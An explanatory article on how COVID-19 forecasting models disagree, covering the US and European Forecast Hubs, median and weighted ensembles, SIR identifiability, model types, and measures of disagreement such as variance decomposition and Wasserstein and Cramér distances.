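# Disagreement Among COVID-19 Forecasting Models: How It Is Measured, Displayed and Read

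## What is an ensemble forecast of an epidemic?

In epidemic forecasting, an ensemble is a set of forecasts of the same quantity that come from different models or from many runs of one model. Each model or run is called a member, or component. Forecasters usually combine the members into a single forecast, which they also tend to call "the ensemble".

Ensemble forecasting predates COVID-19. Weather forecasters have long combined models, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run an influenza forecasting challenge, FluSight, since 2013. Epidemic forecasting expanded during the pandemic, and from March 2020 dozens of university groups, companies, government agencies and private individuals were forecasting COVID-19 in the United States. Their predictions often differed widely.

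### One forecast, taken apart

A forecast's horizon is how far ahead it looks, and it must be defined before anyone can check the forecast. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the convention that most American teams followed. Weeks run from Sunday to Saturday, and a week's new deaths are the cumulative total reported by its closing Saturday minus the total reported by the Saturday before. A forecast submitted on a Monday counts the current week as week one. A two-week-ahead forecast of weekly COVID-19 deaths in Ohio made on Monday 15 February 2021 was therefore for the week ending 27 February, only twelve days later.

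Teams submitted a predictive distribution, which gives probabilities for all possible outcomes, because a single number for that week, say 400 deaths, would not show how sure the forecaster was. They described the distribution with quantiles. If a model's 0.975 quantile is 650 deaths, the forecast probability that the count will be 650 or lower is 97.5%. The format had 23 quantile levels for deaths: 0.01, 0.025, every step of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95, then 0.975 and 0.99. It had only seven for cases, because teams could also forecast cases for more than 3,000 counties and the files had to stay manageable.

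Two quantiles whose levels add up to 1 are the ends of a prediction interval. In an invented example, if a model's 0.025 quantile is 250 and its 0.975 quantile is 650, its 95% prediction interval runs from 250 to 650. The model gives a 2.5% chance of a value below 250 and a 2.5% chance of a value above 650.

A toll of 700 deaths would not by itself discredit the model, since a sound 95% interval should miss about one time in twenty. Intervals are checked by their coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them over many forecasts. Coverage was often too low. In a February 2021 talk, *The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub*, Reich (2021), whose group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst ran the collection, reported that the combined forecast's 95% intervals had covered 87% of death counts and 77% of case counts. One member model's intervals covered 95% of death counts. Those of three others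 covered only 67 to 69%, although all three models scored better on average than a naive baseline that projects the latest count forward. Coverage was much lower during rapid growth. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Johansson, 2024) found that it fell below 50% for state-level case forecasts as the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were building.

The Ohio date is real. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) plots two members' forecasts of deaths in Ohio from that Monday, each on its own vertical scale because the predictions differed by several orders of magnitude. The data available that day included a large spike in reported deaths. Within a week, the data provider had redistributed those deaths over earlier weeks. Ray and colleagues left out the teams' names, noting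 that many forecasters had produced similar outliers at some point.

The usual way to handle conflicting forecasts is to combine them with those of other models in an ensemble. Suppose five member models predict 310, 340, 380, 420 and 9,000 deaths. Their mean is 2,090, which is far from every prediction, while their median is 380. Taking the median in the same way at each of the 23 quantile levels gives a full predictive distribution, called the median ensemble. One extreme forecast barely changes it, but this insensitivity also affects how much of the members' disagreement it shows.

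### The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Almost everything researchers know about disagreement among American COVID-19 models comes from one archive, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which Reich's laboratory set up with CDC in the first week of April 2020. CDC's website first displayed Hub forecasts, from three teams, on 13 April, and the first combined forecast, from six teams, on 27 April. By May 2022 the Hub held over 92 million individual predictions from more than 90 teams and 110 models. In a typical week, 37 models forecast deaths and 30 forecast cases, but only 11 forecast hospital admissions.

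Anyone could submit forecasts to the Hub, using any methods and data. Cramer and colleagues describe a submission as a single file in which each row gives a place, a date, a quantity, a quantile level and a value. The Hub did not store model code. Teams had to submit within two days of making a forecast, so that they could not forecast events that had already happened. Each team also had to name one primary model, and the Hub left small variations on it out of the combined forecast.

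The Hub archived any well-formed forecast, whatever its values, but had stricter rules for including a model in the ensemble. The model had to supply every quantile at every horizon. For cumulative deaths, which can fall only if someone corrects the records, the Hub excluded any model that gave more than a 10% chance of a fall in the first week. It also excluded models that predicted more deaths than a place had inhabitants.

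Each week, teams submitted their forecasts by Monday, automated checks caught formatting errors, and a member of the Hub's staff ran a script that merged the forecasts in about half an hour. People looked over the resulting plots, then CDC reviewed the numbers and updated its own page on Thursday. For example, the ensemble on CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2021) page for the week of 11 January 2021 combined forecasts from 39 modelling groups and predicted 16,200 to 29,600 new deaths nationally in the week ending 6 February.

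The COVID-19 Forecast Hub at first combined its members' forecasts by averaging their quantiles. From the week of 28 July 2020 it took the median of the quantiles instead, according to its methods page. Reich (2021), in a talk titled *The computational science of infectious disease forecasting*, explained that the Hub could not ask public health officials to defend a forecast that exploded because one or two models had gone "off the rails". With the median, the staff also did not have to inspect models and remove bad ones by hand.

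An ensemble can give more weight to members with better records. But Ray and colleagues saw some forecasters swing between the best and the worst of the field within a few weeks, which makes past performance an unreliable basis for weights. Weighted means did not prevent the explosions either. For deaths, though, evidence for weighting built up, and in November 2021 the Hub switched its official death forecast to a weighted median of the ten members with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks.

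On the weighted interval score, lower is better. For a single 95% interval, the score is the interval's width plus, if the outcome falls outside it, 40 times the distance by which it missed. A hypothetical interval of 250 to 650 scores 400 if the count lands inside it and 400 + 40 × 50 = 2,400 if the count is 700. A wide interval raises the score, but a narrow interval that misses the outcome can raise it much more. The full score is a weighted average over many intervals, together with the error of the median.

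Reich's talk shows how scores can become weights. If *r*ₘ is the score of member *m* relative to the naive baseline, then its weight is

*w*ₘ = exp(−θ*r*ₘ) / Σⱼ exp(−θ*r*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over all members and θ is a number, zero or larger, that the Hub estimates from past forecasts. With θ at zero all members count equally, and as θ grows the best one takes everything. To find the weighted median, sort the members' values from low to high, add up their weights in that order, and stop at the first value where the running total reaches one half.

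In September 2021 the Hub shortened its official case forecasts to one week ahead and its hospital forecasts to 14 days, because longer forecasts had proved unreliable. CDC stopped publicising case forecasts that December. The combined case forecasts ended in February 2023 and the combined death forecasts in March 2023. The Hub at Amherst stopped taking submissions on 1 May 2024.

CDC's Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics now coordinates a Forecast Hub, as CDC's *Behind the Model* explains. The Hub mainly forecasts hospital admissions, which are widely reported and, unlike deaths, still common enough to forecast. Hospitals can also use these forecasts to plan, for instance by adding staff or postponing elective surgery. The combined forecast is again a plain median of all eligible forecasts. Since June 2025 the Hub has also accepted forecasts of the share of emergency department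 visits due to COVID-19. Far fewer models contribute than before. CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) page, updated on 16 October, lists 13 forecasts of admissions from 12 groups. Their combined forecast for the week ending 24 October 2026 was about 3,600 admissions nationwide, with a 95% interval of 2,500 to 5,800.

The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control funds, began collecting forecasts for 32 countries in March 2021 and gathered 48 models in its first year, according to *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023). It too combined forecasts by taking their mean at first, then switched to the median within months. Researchers still use its archive to study how many models a combined forecast needs, most recently in *The influence of ensemble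 size and composition* (Funk, 2026).

### Forecasts and scenario projections

Many of the best-known pandemic curves were scenario projections rather than forecasts of what will happen. A scenario projection estimates what would happen if certain assumptions held, for example if vaccination reached a given level or a new variant took over. Projections often run months ahead, while the Hub's combined forecasts stopped at four weeks, a limit CDC staff chose because they considered forecasts that far ahead still useful and tolerably accurate.

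Forecasting models, like projections, contain assumptions about the future, and some of the Hub's teams included assumptions about social distancing, policy changes or vaccination rates. If a forecaster assumes that a state will keep its restrictions and the state lifts them, the forecast is wrong, and the archive records the error. A projection made on the same assumption has not failed, because it described only what would happen if the restrictions stayed.

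Two projections of the same epidemic can differ because they answer different questions, and then there is nothing to reconcile. Hub forecasts share a common format, so two forecasts of the same count for Ohio in the same week cannot differ for that reason. This is a large part of why researchers use Hub data to study disagreement.

Reich pointed out that an outbreak forecast, unlike a weather forecast, could change what it predicts. In December 2020, by his account, 23 campuses of one university delayed opening after its president looked at the Hub's combined forecasts with an epidemiologist on the faculty. If enough people act on a grim forecast, some of the predicted deaths may never happen, and the forecast will score badly because people used it. Over two weeks the effect is probably small, since most of the people who will die in that time are already infected, but over months it could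 be large.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Consistency is how closely the members' predictions for the same place, date and quantity agree. Accuracy is how close a prediction comes to the value later recorded. The two are easy to confuse because lines on a chart that all point the same way look reliable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that four models made predictions for the Ohio week and the recorded count turned out to be 400 deaths.

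| | Predictions | Range | Median | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree and right | 390, 395, 405, 410 | 20 | 400 | 0 |
| Agree and wrong | 190, 195, 205, 210 | 20 | 200 | −200 |
| Disagree around the truth | 200, 300, 500, 600 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Disagree and all miss | 600, 700, 900, 1,000 | 400 | 800 | +400 |

Nobody can fill in the last column on the day the forecasts come out. The range is known by then, but it is 20 both for the models that got it right and for the models that missed half the deaths. In the case where the forecasts fall on both sides of the true number, every model is off by at least 100, but the median is exactly right because the errors cancel. When all the models miss on the same side, the median misses on that side too.

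The models did sometimes err on the same side. Reich reported in June 2021 that most of the Hub's members tended to miss the points where an epidemic changed direction, so the combined forecast missed them too. Determining whether close agreement still went with smaller errors on average requires checking the records.

"Consistent" can mean two things when describing forecasts. In slides from February 2021, Reich called the Hub's combined forecast the "most consistent" model, meaning that it ranked in the top half of all death forecasts more than 75% of the time. In this sense, a single model is consistent if it performs steadily across weeks and places. The word can also mean that two or more models agree, which anyone can measure before the outcomes are known.

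## Why do models fitted to the same data predict different epidemics?

Most COVID-19 forecasters started from the same public counts of cases and deaths. Those counts left out some information that models need, such as how long people stay infectious, so each team had to make its own estimates or assumptions. Teams also built different kinds of model, made different guesses about what people and governments would do next, and selected and corrected their data differently.

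The gaps alone can produce very different forecasts. Two people can fit the simplest epidemic model to identical data and still predict epidemics of different sizes.

### One growth rate, several epidemics

The SIR model divides a population of *N* people into the susceptible (*S*), the infected (*I*) and the recovered (*R*). The transmission rate, β, is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. *D* is the average number of days a person stays infectious, so infected people recover at a rate of 1/*D* a day. The three groups then change as follows:

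*dS/dt* = −β*SI*/*N*

*dI/dt* = β*SI*/*N* − *I*/*D*

*dR/dt* = *I*/*D*

Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so *S*/*N* is close to 1 and the middle equation simplifies to *dI/dt* = (β − 1/*D*)*I*. Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate *r* = β − 1/*D*. Modelers can estimate *r* from early data, but many pairs of β and *D* give the same *r*. For example, if *r* is 0.1 per day, infections double about once a week. An infectious period of 5 days with β = 0.3 gives this growth rate, and so does a period of 10 days with β = 0.2.

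These two pairs give different values of the basic reproduction number, *R*₀, which is the number of people an infected person infects in total while everyone else is susceptible. *R*₀ equals β*D*, or 1 + *rD*, so it is 1.5 for the shorter period and 2.0 for the longer.

Infections peak when *dI/dt* is zero, which happens when *S*/*N* has fallen to 1/*R*₀. To find how many people are infectious at that moment, divide the second equation by the first, which removes time:

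*dI/dS* = −1 + *N*/(*R*₀*S*)

Write *s* and *i* for the susceptible and infectious shares of the population. Integrating from the start, when *s* is almost 1 and *i* almost 0, gives

*i* = 1 − *s* + ln(*s*)/*R*₀

and putting in *s* = 1/*R*₀ gives the peak:

*i*(peak) = 1 − (1 + ln *R*₀)/*R*₀

At the peak, the share of people infected at the same time, *i*, is 1 − 1.405/1.5, or 6.3%, for *R*₀ = 1.5 and 1 − 1.693/2, or 15.3%, for *R*₀ = 2.0. The epidemic ends when *i* returns to zero. The share of people who have been infected by then, *z*, satisfies *z* = 1 − e^(−*R*₀*z*), which gives 58% for *R*₀ = 1.5 and 80% for *R*₀ = 2.0.

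| Infectious period | Transmission rate per day | Reproduction number | Infectious at the peak | Infected in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.10 | 1.1 | 0.4% | 18% |
| 5 days | 0.30 | 1.5 | 6% | 58% |
| 10 days | 0.20 | 2.0 | 15% | 80% |
| 20 days | 0.15 | 3.0 | 30% | 94% |

All four rows have a growth rate of 0.1 a day. In a city of a million with 10 infectious people on day 0, the versions with 5-day and 10-day infectious periods both have about 200 infectious people on day 30. On day 60 they have roughly 3,900 and 3,970, a 2% gap that would be too small to detect in noisy case reports. At their peaks they have 63,000 and 153,000 infectious people.

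Modellers call this a lack of identifiability. *Parameter estimation in the SIR model from early infections* (2020) shows that an early count of everyone infected so far, like a count of everyone infectious today, determines only the difference between the two rates. The problem also arises with other diseases. *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (2014) considers an outbreak growing at 1/28 a day and finds that reproduction numbers of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 all fit the early data equally well but lead to epidemics of different sizes.

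More data help, but slowly. In the simulations in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023), estimates of the growth rate quickly settled on the right value, while estimates of the separate rates took much longer. In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) explain theoretically why noisy observations from well before the peak give poor estimates of the parameters.

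The share of infections that tests detect is also unknown. With a reproduction number of 2.0, the SIR epidemic peaks once half the population has caught the disease. If tests find one infection in ten, the peak comes after 50,000 reported cases per million people; if they find one in four, it comes after 125,000. *Data-driven Identification of Number of Unreported Cases for COVID-19* (2020) concludes that this share cannot be estimated reliably from the early part of an epidemic. Larger models have more unknowns of this kind. *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models* (Gallo, Frasca and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of asymptomatic carriers, whose number has to be estimated with the model when it cannot be observed.

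### The same fit from different starting points

Sometimes an arbitrary detail of the computation determines which pair of values a modeller ends up with. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use the SIR model to introduce their study of machine learning. They call a fitting procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on the available test.

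They generated an epidemic from the SIR equations, so that the model they fitted was exactly right, and hid everything after an early cut-off date. They then estimated β and *D* by gradient descent, which starts from a guess and adjusts it in small steps to reduce the error. They varied only the starting guess for *D*.

The fitted curves matched the observed infections identically. After the cut-off they diverged, and two of them had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The table above shows how that can happen, since its 1-day and 20-day rows differ about 70-fold at the peak. The spread of the curves also depended on the distribution from which D'Amour and colleagues drew the starting guesses. The spread of an ensemble made by running one model many times may therefore partly reflect a setting that someone chose for convenience.

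Real epidemic models are less exposed to this problem, according to D'Amour and colleagues, because modellers test them on forecasting tasks and use outside evidence. Studies of how long patients carry the virus narrow down *D*, and surveys of how often people meet narrow down β. Such evidence rules out an infectious period of 1 day for COVID-19. It is less likely to lead every team to choose the same number of days, and the difference between 5 and 10 days was enough to more than double the peak.

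### Different kinds of model

So far only the numbers inside the model have changed. The COVID-19 teams also disagreed about what to put in a model at all. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, list the methods of thirteen teams, which cover most of the range:

- Compartmental models extend SIR with further groups, such as people who are infected but not yet infectious, or cases that tests miss.
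- Agent-based models simulate individuals. One Polish model moves them between cities, and another uses census data and simulates contact tracing and quarantine.
- Growth-rate and trend models estimate how fast counts are changing and extend the change forward. The version from Los Alamos National Laboratory predicts deaths as a fraction of predicted cases.
- Human judgement can replace a model altogether. In one entry, experts and non-experts drew their own forecasts in a web app, and the team averaged them.

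Machine-learning models find patterns in past data without equations for transmission. According to *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, one that uses gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees) is among the top performers in CDC's Hub. Researchers often divide all these methods into mechanistic models, which represent how infection spreads, and the rest. In *A scoping review of COVID-19 modelling studies in Belgium 2020-2024*, about 43% of 105 models were mechanistic.

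The choice affects later predictions even when the models fit early data equally well. A plain exponential curve fitted to the invented city above matches the first weeks as well as any SIR model does. But it doesn't account for susceptible people running out, so by day 115 it predicts one million infectious people, the city's entire population.

Even among mechanistic models, a good fit is weak evidence that a model's structure is right. In *Model distinguishability and inference robustness in mechanisms of cholera transmission*, Lee, Kelly and colleagues (2018) fitted five cholera models that differed in how people catch the disease and how they lose immunity. They fitted each model to data simulated from all five, and to records of a 2006 epidemic in Angola. Every model fitted every data set. Forecasts made early in the simulated outbreaks failed, but after the peak most of the models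 followed the decline about equally well.

### Guesses about behaviour and policy

The transmission rate falls when people stay at home and rises when schools reopen, so a forecaster has to assume, explicitly or by default, how it will change. If infections keep growing at a rate of 0.1 a day, they multiply by about 4 in two weeks and 16 in four weeks. If a new restriction immediately halves the growth rate, they multiply by about 2 in two weeks and 4 in four weeks.

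Some of the thirteen teams wrote restrictions into their models, but many preferred to wait until a change showed up in the data. The team at the University of California, Los Angeles, assumed that reopening would increase the number of susceptible people. *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions reduce the accuracy* (Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues, 2023) identifies such policy changes as a cause of poor forecasts.

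Models can also disagree because they make different assumptions about seasonal effects. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* compared seven models that covered many countries. Their predictions largely converged for June to August 2020, but diverged again in forecasts made that autumn for the following months. The paper suggests the likely cause was different assumptions about how much winter would increase transmission.

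### Different data, and data that change

Teams usually don't fit their models to exactly the same data. They could take their counts from Johns Hopkins University or the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, and could add hospital records or mobile phone data on people's movements. The choice of data can change the results even when the model stays the same. In *Collaborative outbreak modelling for decision support*, Sherratt (2024) describes using one method to estimate England's reproduction number separately from positive tests, hospital admissions and deaths, and getting different results.

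Changes in testing and reporting also affect case counts. In early September 2020 Poland tightened its criteria so that a person needed four symptoms to get a test, and in late October it relaxed them to one. A rise in cases after that could come from wider spread of the virus or from the looser rule. On 24 November the Polish authorities added 22,000 cases from earlier weeks to the record. Only two teams, both based in Poland, allowed for the addition. As with the spike in Ohio's deaths, a forecaster who used the latest figure without correcting it would have started from too high a number.

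### Germany and Poland, autumn 2020

Bracher and colleagues filed their evaluation plan in a public registry on 8 October 2020, before any forecasts came in, so they could not choose a flattering score afterwards. Over the next ten weeks, to 19 December, the thirteen teams forecast weekly cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. The second wave was rising in both countries, and their governments were tightening restrictions.

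At such short horizons, it should hardly matter whether the infectious period is 5 or 10 days, because the SIR curves coincide while few people have been infected. The forecasts still differed widely. On 19 October, some models predicted that German cases would return to the lower level of previous weeks, while others predicted exponential growth. Several had correctly identified the upward trend, but cases then flattened, presumably because of a partial lockdown and a new testing regime.

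By 9 November cases had begun to flatten, having risen more slowly in the previous week than almost every model had predicted. Forecasters could not be sure whether infections were slowing or laboratories were running out of capacity, and the forecasts issued that day again predicted quite different trends. Many models, and the combined forecast, predicted too many cases in the first half of the month because they were still following the earlier trend.

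The teams differed just as much in how sure they were. Some prediction intervals were so narrow that they barely show on the charts, while those of the Los Alamos model were wide. On almost every forecast date, at least one pair of models had 95% intervals that overlapped little or not at all, and when two intervals do not overlap, at least one must miss the actual outcome.

Most of the models gave prediction intervals that were too narrow. For German cases one week ahead, the 95% intervals of a model built on county-level reproduction numbers contained the outcome in only 2 of 10 weeks. The intervals of a simple statistical baseline, which the organisers had added for comparison, contained it in 9 of 10 weeks, but they were very wide.

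### Does the type of model explain the differences?

The split between mechanistic and statistical models does not seem to explain the disagreement. Bracher and colleagues found no clear sign that any category of model performed better, though they acknowledge that ten weeks is a short record. When German cases flattened, forecasts based on human judgement adapted quickly, while growth-rate models tended to overshoot. But two models that ignored restrictions altogether also adapted quickly, and performance varied a great deal within each category.

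Sherratt, Grah and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy*, scored 181,851 predictions from 47 models in the European Hub over two years. Some model structures had better raw scores than others, but not every model had forecast the same countries in the same weeks, and some targets are much harder than others. After adjusting for country, time, the state of the epidemic and the forecast horizon, they found little systematic difference between structures. Models built for a single country did slightly better than those covering several, though the evidence for this was weak.

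Model types that are equally accurate on average can still make different predictions in a given week. If each type had its own characteristic errors, mixing types should let the errors cancel and improve the combined forecast. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) tested this on European forecasts in *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance* and found no clear advantage for mixed ensembles over those built from a single type. They had few single-type ensembles to compare, so this is weak evidence.

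*Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee, 2026) ranked 14 models by their accuracy on 324 simulated outbreaks. Both statistical and mechanistic models ranked near the top. When the forecast horizon lengthened from 7 to 14 days, mechanistic models did better relative to the others, while models that extrapolate from recent values did worse.

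The models' ranks also changed with the phase of the outbreak. A statistical model that predicts admissions, infections and mobility from their own recent history did very well when transmission was high, but six others outperformed it when transmission was low. The type of model may therefore matter a lot in a particular week but have little effect on average performance over two years.

In these simulations, Béchade and colleagues gave one compartmental model the true recovery rates and had another estimate them from the data. The model given the true rates had only a marginally better weighted interval score, and its point forecasts were worse. This fits the SIR arithmetic. Over a week or two, the growth rate matters far more than the infectious period, so knowing the period exactly helps a forecaster little.

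Sherratt, Grah and colleagues report substantial differences in performance between models that their analysis could not explain. Bracher and colleagues expect that accuracy also depends on how a team calibrates its model, how carefully it tunes the model by hand, and what it knows about new restrictions. Two teams that both use compartmental models can differ in all of these ways.

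## How is disagreement between forecasts measured?

Two forecasts can differ in their central prediction, the width of their intervals, or both. The simplest measures of disagreement compare one number from each forecast, usually the median. More detailed measures also use the interval widths, or every quantile a team submitted.

All measures of disagreement need forecasts of the same quantity for the same place and week, made at about the same time. A forecast issued on 5 May can use four more days of data than one issued on 1 May, so the two may differ even if they come from the same model.

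### Spread of the central predictions

The range is the highest prediction minus the lowest. For the five invented forecasts of 310, 340, 380, 420 and 9,000 deaths, it is 8,690, or 110 without the last one. The range also tends to grow with the number of models. Five predictions drawn at random from one bell curve have an average range of 2.3 standard deviations, and 20 have an average range of 3.7. In a typical week the Hub had 37 models for deaths and 11 for hospital admissions, so comparing ranges would exaggerate the disagreement about deaths.

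The standard deviation uses every prediction. If *M* models predict *x*₁ to *x*ₘ and their mean is *x̄*, it is

*s* = √[ Σ(*x*ₘ − *x̄*)² / *M* ]

For the five forecasts, *s* is about 3,455, but without the 9,000 it is 41. Squaring the distances gives an outlier great influence, and the Hub received outliers regularly. The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the predictions, changes much less, from 80 with the outlier to 58 without it. But it would still be 80 if the lowest model had predicted no deaths.

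A standard deviation of 41 is a modest disagreement when the models predict about 360 deaths, and a very large one when they predict 50. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, *s*/*x̄*, which is 0.11 for the four forecasts without the outlier. Readers can use it to compare disagreement between large and small states, or between a wave and a lull.

The coefficient of variation works badly when forecasts are close to zero. If five models predict 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6 deaths in a county, the coefficient is 1.05, nine times as high as for the four state forecasts, although the county forecasts are at most six deaths apart. If every model predicts zero, the coefficient is undefined. The choice of formula can therefore affect which weeks seem to have the most disagreement, because the standard deviation tends to peak when the epidemic does, while the coefficient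 of variation often rises when the epidemic has almost died out. Anyone using a tool such as *EPIsembleVis*, which reports the dispersion of predictions as a measure of uncertainty, needs to know whether that dispersion is absolute or relative to the mean.

Analysts can also take the logarithms of the forecasts before measuring their spread. Epidemics grow by multiplication, so it makes sense to measure the factor by which models differ. The standard deviation of the natural logarithms is 0.11 for the four forecasts and 1.29 with the outlier added, an 11-fold increase compared with 83-fold on the ordinary scale. *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (2023) also uses logarithms when scoring forecasts against outcomes, because models often produce extreme outliers while an epidemic is growing exponentially. Zero has no logarithm, so analysts usually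 add 1 to every count, which again distorts the smallest numbers most.

None of these measures uses the prediction intervals. If two models both have a median of 400 deaths, the standard deviation of their medians is zero, even if one model's 95% interval is 380 to 420 and the other's is 100 to 1,500.

### Disagreement between models and uncertainty within them

Suppose three models forecast next month's weekly deaths as normal distributions with means of 800, 1,000 and 1,200, each with a standard deviation of 100. A reader with no reason to prefer one model faces more uncertainty than any single forecast shows, because the reader also does not know which model to believe.

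To put a number on this, choose one of the three models at random and then draw an outcome from its distribution. The expected squared distance between that outcome and the overall mean, μ, has two parts. One is the chosen model's own variance, σᵢ², and the other is the squared distance between that model's mean and the overall mean. Averaging over *N* models gives

σ² = (1/*N*) Σσᵢ² + (1/*N*) Σ(μᵢ − μ)²

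Statisticians call the left-hand sum the within-model variance and the right-hand sum the between-model variance.

| Model's mean | Model's own variance | Squared distance from 1,000 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 1,200 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Average | 10,000 | 26,667 | 36,667 |

Disagreement between the models accounts for 26,667 of the total variance of 36,667, or about 73%. The total standard deviation is about 191, nearly twice that of any single model. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula with a weight for each model instead of 1/*N*. The total variance is the variance of the linear pool, a combined forecast that averages the models' probabilities.

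If each model has a standard deviation of 300 and the means stay the same, the between-model variance is still 26,667, but the within-model variance is 90,000, so disagreement accounts for only 23% of the total. This change doesn't affect the spread of the means, but it does affect how much the forecasts overlap. With the narrow forecasts, the 95% intervals of the lowest and highest models are 604 to 996 and 1,004 to 1,396, which do not overlap. With the wide forecasts, they are 212 to 1,388 and 612 to 1,788, so any outcome from 612 to 1,388 falls within both.

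The percentage is reliable only if the models' own intervals are, and those were often too narrow. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* tested 22 individual models and found only six statistically accurate, mostly because the others understated their uncertainty. If the three models above should have had standard deviations of 200, the share due to disagreement would be 40% instead of 73%. A high between-model share can therefore mean that the forecasts are far apart or that the models' intervals are too narrow.

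In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, several teams projected the effects of different interventions on an outbreak. The variation between models was similar to or greater than the variation within any one of them. Measured by interquartile range, individual models tended to capture less than half of the uncertainty in the combined projection. The same is true of the three invented forecasts. Each has an interquartile range of 135, about 44% of the linear pool's range of about 304.

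Forecast Hub files contain quantiles, so anyone using this formula has to estimate the means and variances from them. For a normal distribution, the width of the 95% interval divided by 3.92 gives the standard deviation, but this is only a rough guide for the many epidemic forecasts with a long upper tail. The formula is also as sensitive to outliers as the ordinary standard deviation. If one model predicts 9,000 deaths, nearly all the variance will be between models, even if the others agree closely.

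### Distances between whole forecasts

Hospital planners may care less about the median than about the chance of running out of beds. In the same outbreak study, the median peak in hospital patients was comparable under remaining closed and under a two-week intervention. But for a county with 200 beds, the chance of exceeding capacity was 11% under closure and 34% under the two-week intervention. A measure based on medians would show little difference between these two projections.

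Distances between distributions compare forecasts at every level. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that one model gives to a count of *x* or lower, and *G*(*x*) the probability given by another. Plotted against *x*, these are two rising curves. The Wasserstein distance (strictly, the 1-Wasserstein distance) is the area between them:

*W* = ∫ |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)| d*x*

It is also the average gap between the two models' quantiles, taken over all levels from 0 to 1. The Cramér distance squares the difference in probability before adding it up:

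*C* = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*))² d*x*

Both are zero only when the forecasts are identical, and both come out in the units of the forecast, such as deaths. They treat small differences in opposite ways, though. Resin, Wolffram and colleagues (2024), in *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances*, give exact formulas for normal distributions, and with standard deviations of 100 these yield:

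| Means of the two forecasts | Wasserstein distance | Cramér distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,020 | 20 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 and 1,200 | 200 | 97 |
| 800 and 1,200 | 400 | 287 |

When two forecasts differ only in their means, the Wasserstein distance between them is the difference between the means. The Cramér distance is very small while the forecasts overlap almost completely. Once they have separated, it grows by nearly one death for each extra death between the means.

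#### Computing a distance from quantiles

Suppose model A's 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 quantiles are 300, 400 and 500 deaths, and model B's are 450, 600 and 750. The gaps are 150, 200 and 250, so the Wasserstein distance is roughly their average, 200.

The Hub's software calculates the Cramér distance with a function called *calc_cramers_dist_one_model_pair*. One of its rules puts all six quantiles in order (300, 400, 450, 500, 600, 750). It then moves up the list, adding 1 to a running count at each of A's quantiles and subtracting 1 at each of B's, which gives counts of 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1 in the five gaps. With *K* evenly spaced quantiles per model, the count divided by *K* + 1 approximates the difference between the two cumulative probabilities. Squaring each count, multiplying it by the width of its gap and adding up the results gives 100 + 200 + 50 + 400 + 150 = 900. Here *K* is 3, so dividing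 by 4² gives a Cramér distance of about 56. The true distance between two normal distributions with these quartiles is 61, so three quantiles give a fairly close approximation.

The Hub's 23 quantile levels are closer together in the tails, so the function has other rules that use the actual levels. These rules also work when two models supply different sets of quantiles.

Another rule replaces the squared count *b*² with *b*(*b* + 1) and divides by *K*(*K* + 1). According to the documentation of a related function, *calc cramers dist equal space*, the result equals the weighted interval score when a single number takes the place of one forecast. Because the observed outcome is a single number, an analyst can use this rule to put the disagreement between two models and the error of either one on the same scale. With only three quantiles, however, the rule gives 125 for models A and B, more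 than twice the true distance. Distances computed with different rules are comparable only if the forecasts have many quantiles.

#### Distances between COVID-19 models

Each distance compares two forecasts, so 37 models make 666 pairs for every place, week and horizon. Zhang (2022), a poster from the University of Virginia's Biocomplexity Institute, uses heat maps to show the Wasserstein distances between pairs of COVID-19 models at horizons of 1, 10, 20 and 28 days. One day ahead, MOBS-GLEAM_COVID, from Northeastern University, differed most from the other models because of the spread of its predictions. A comparison of medians would not have shown this difference. Further ahead, GT-DeepCOVID, a deep-learning model, differed most.

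Zhang listed adjusting the distances for time and place as future work. Without this adjustment, an average over states mostly reflects the states with the most deaths. Taking logarithms also helps. *Assessment of Simulation-based Inference Methods for Stochastic Compartmental Models in Epidemiological Research* (2025) computes Wasserstein distances on a logarithmic scale to compare estimates of epidemic parameters, and interprets the result as the average factor needed to turn one distribution into the other. Every quantile of model B is 1.5 times the matching quantile of model A, so their distance on this scale is ln 1.5, or 0.41, and it would be the same in a state with a tenth as many deaths.

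The study also measures the distance between repeated samples of 1,000 draws from the same distribution. That distance comes from chance alone, so two models whose forecasts are no further apart have not been shown to disagree. This check would suit models whose forecasts are collections of simulation runs.

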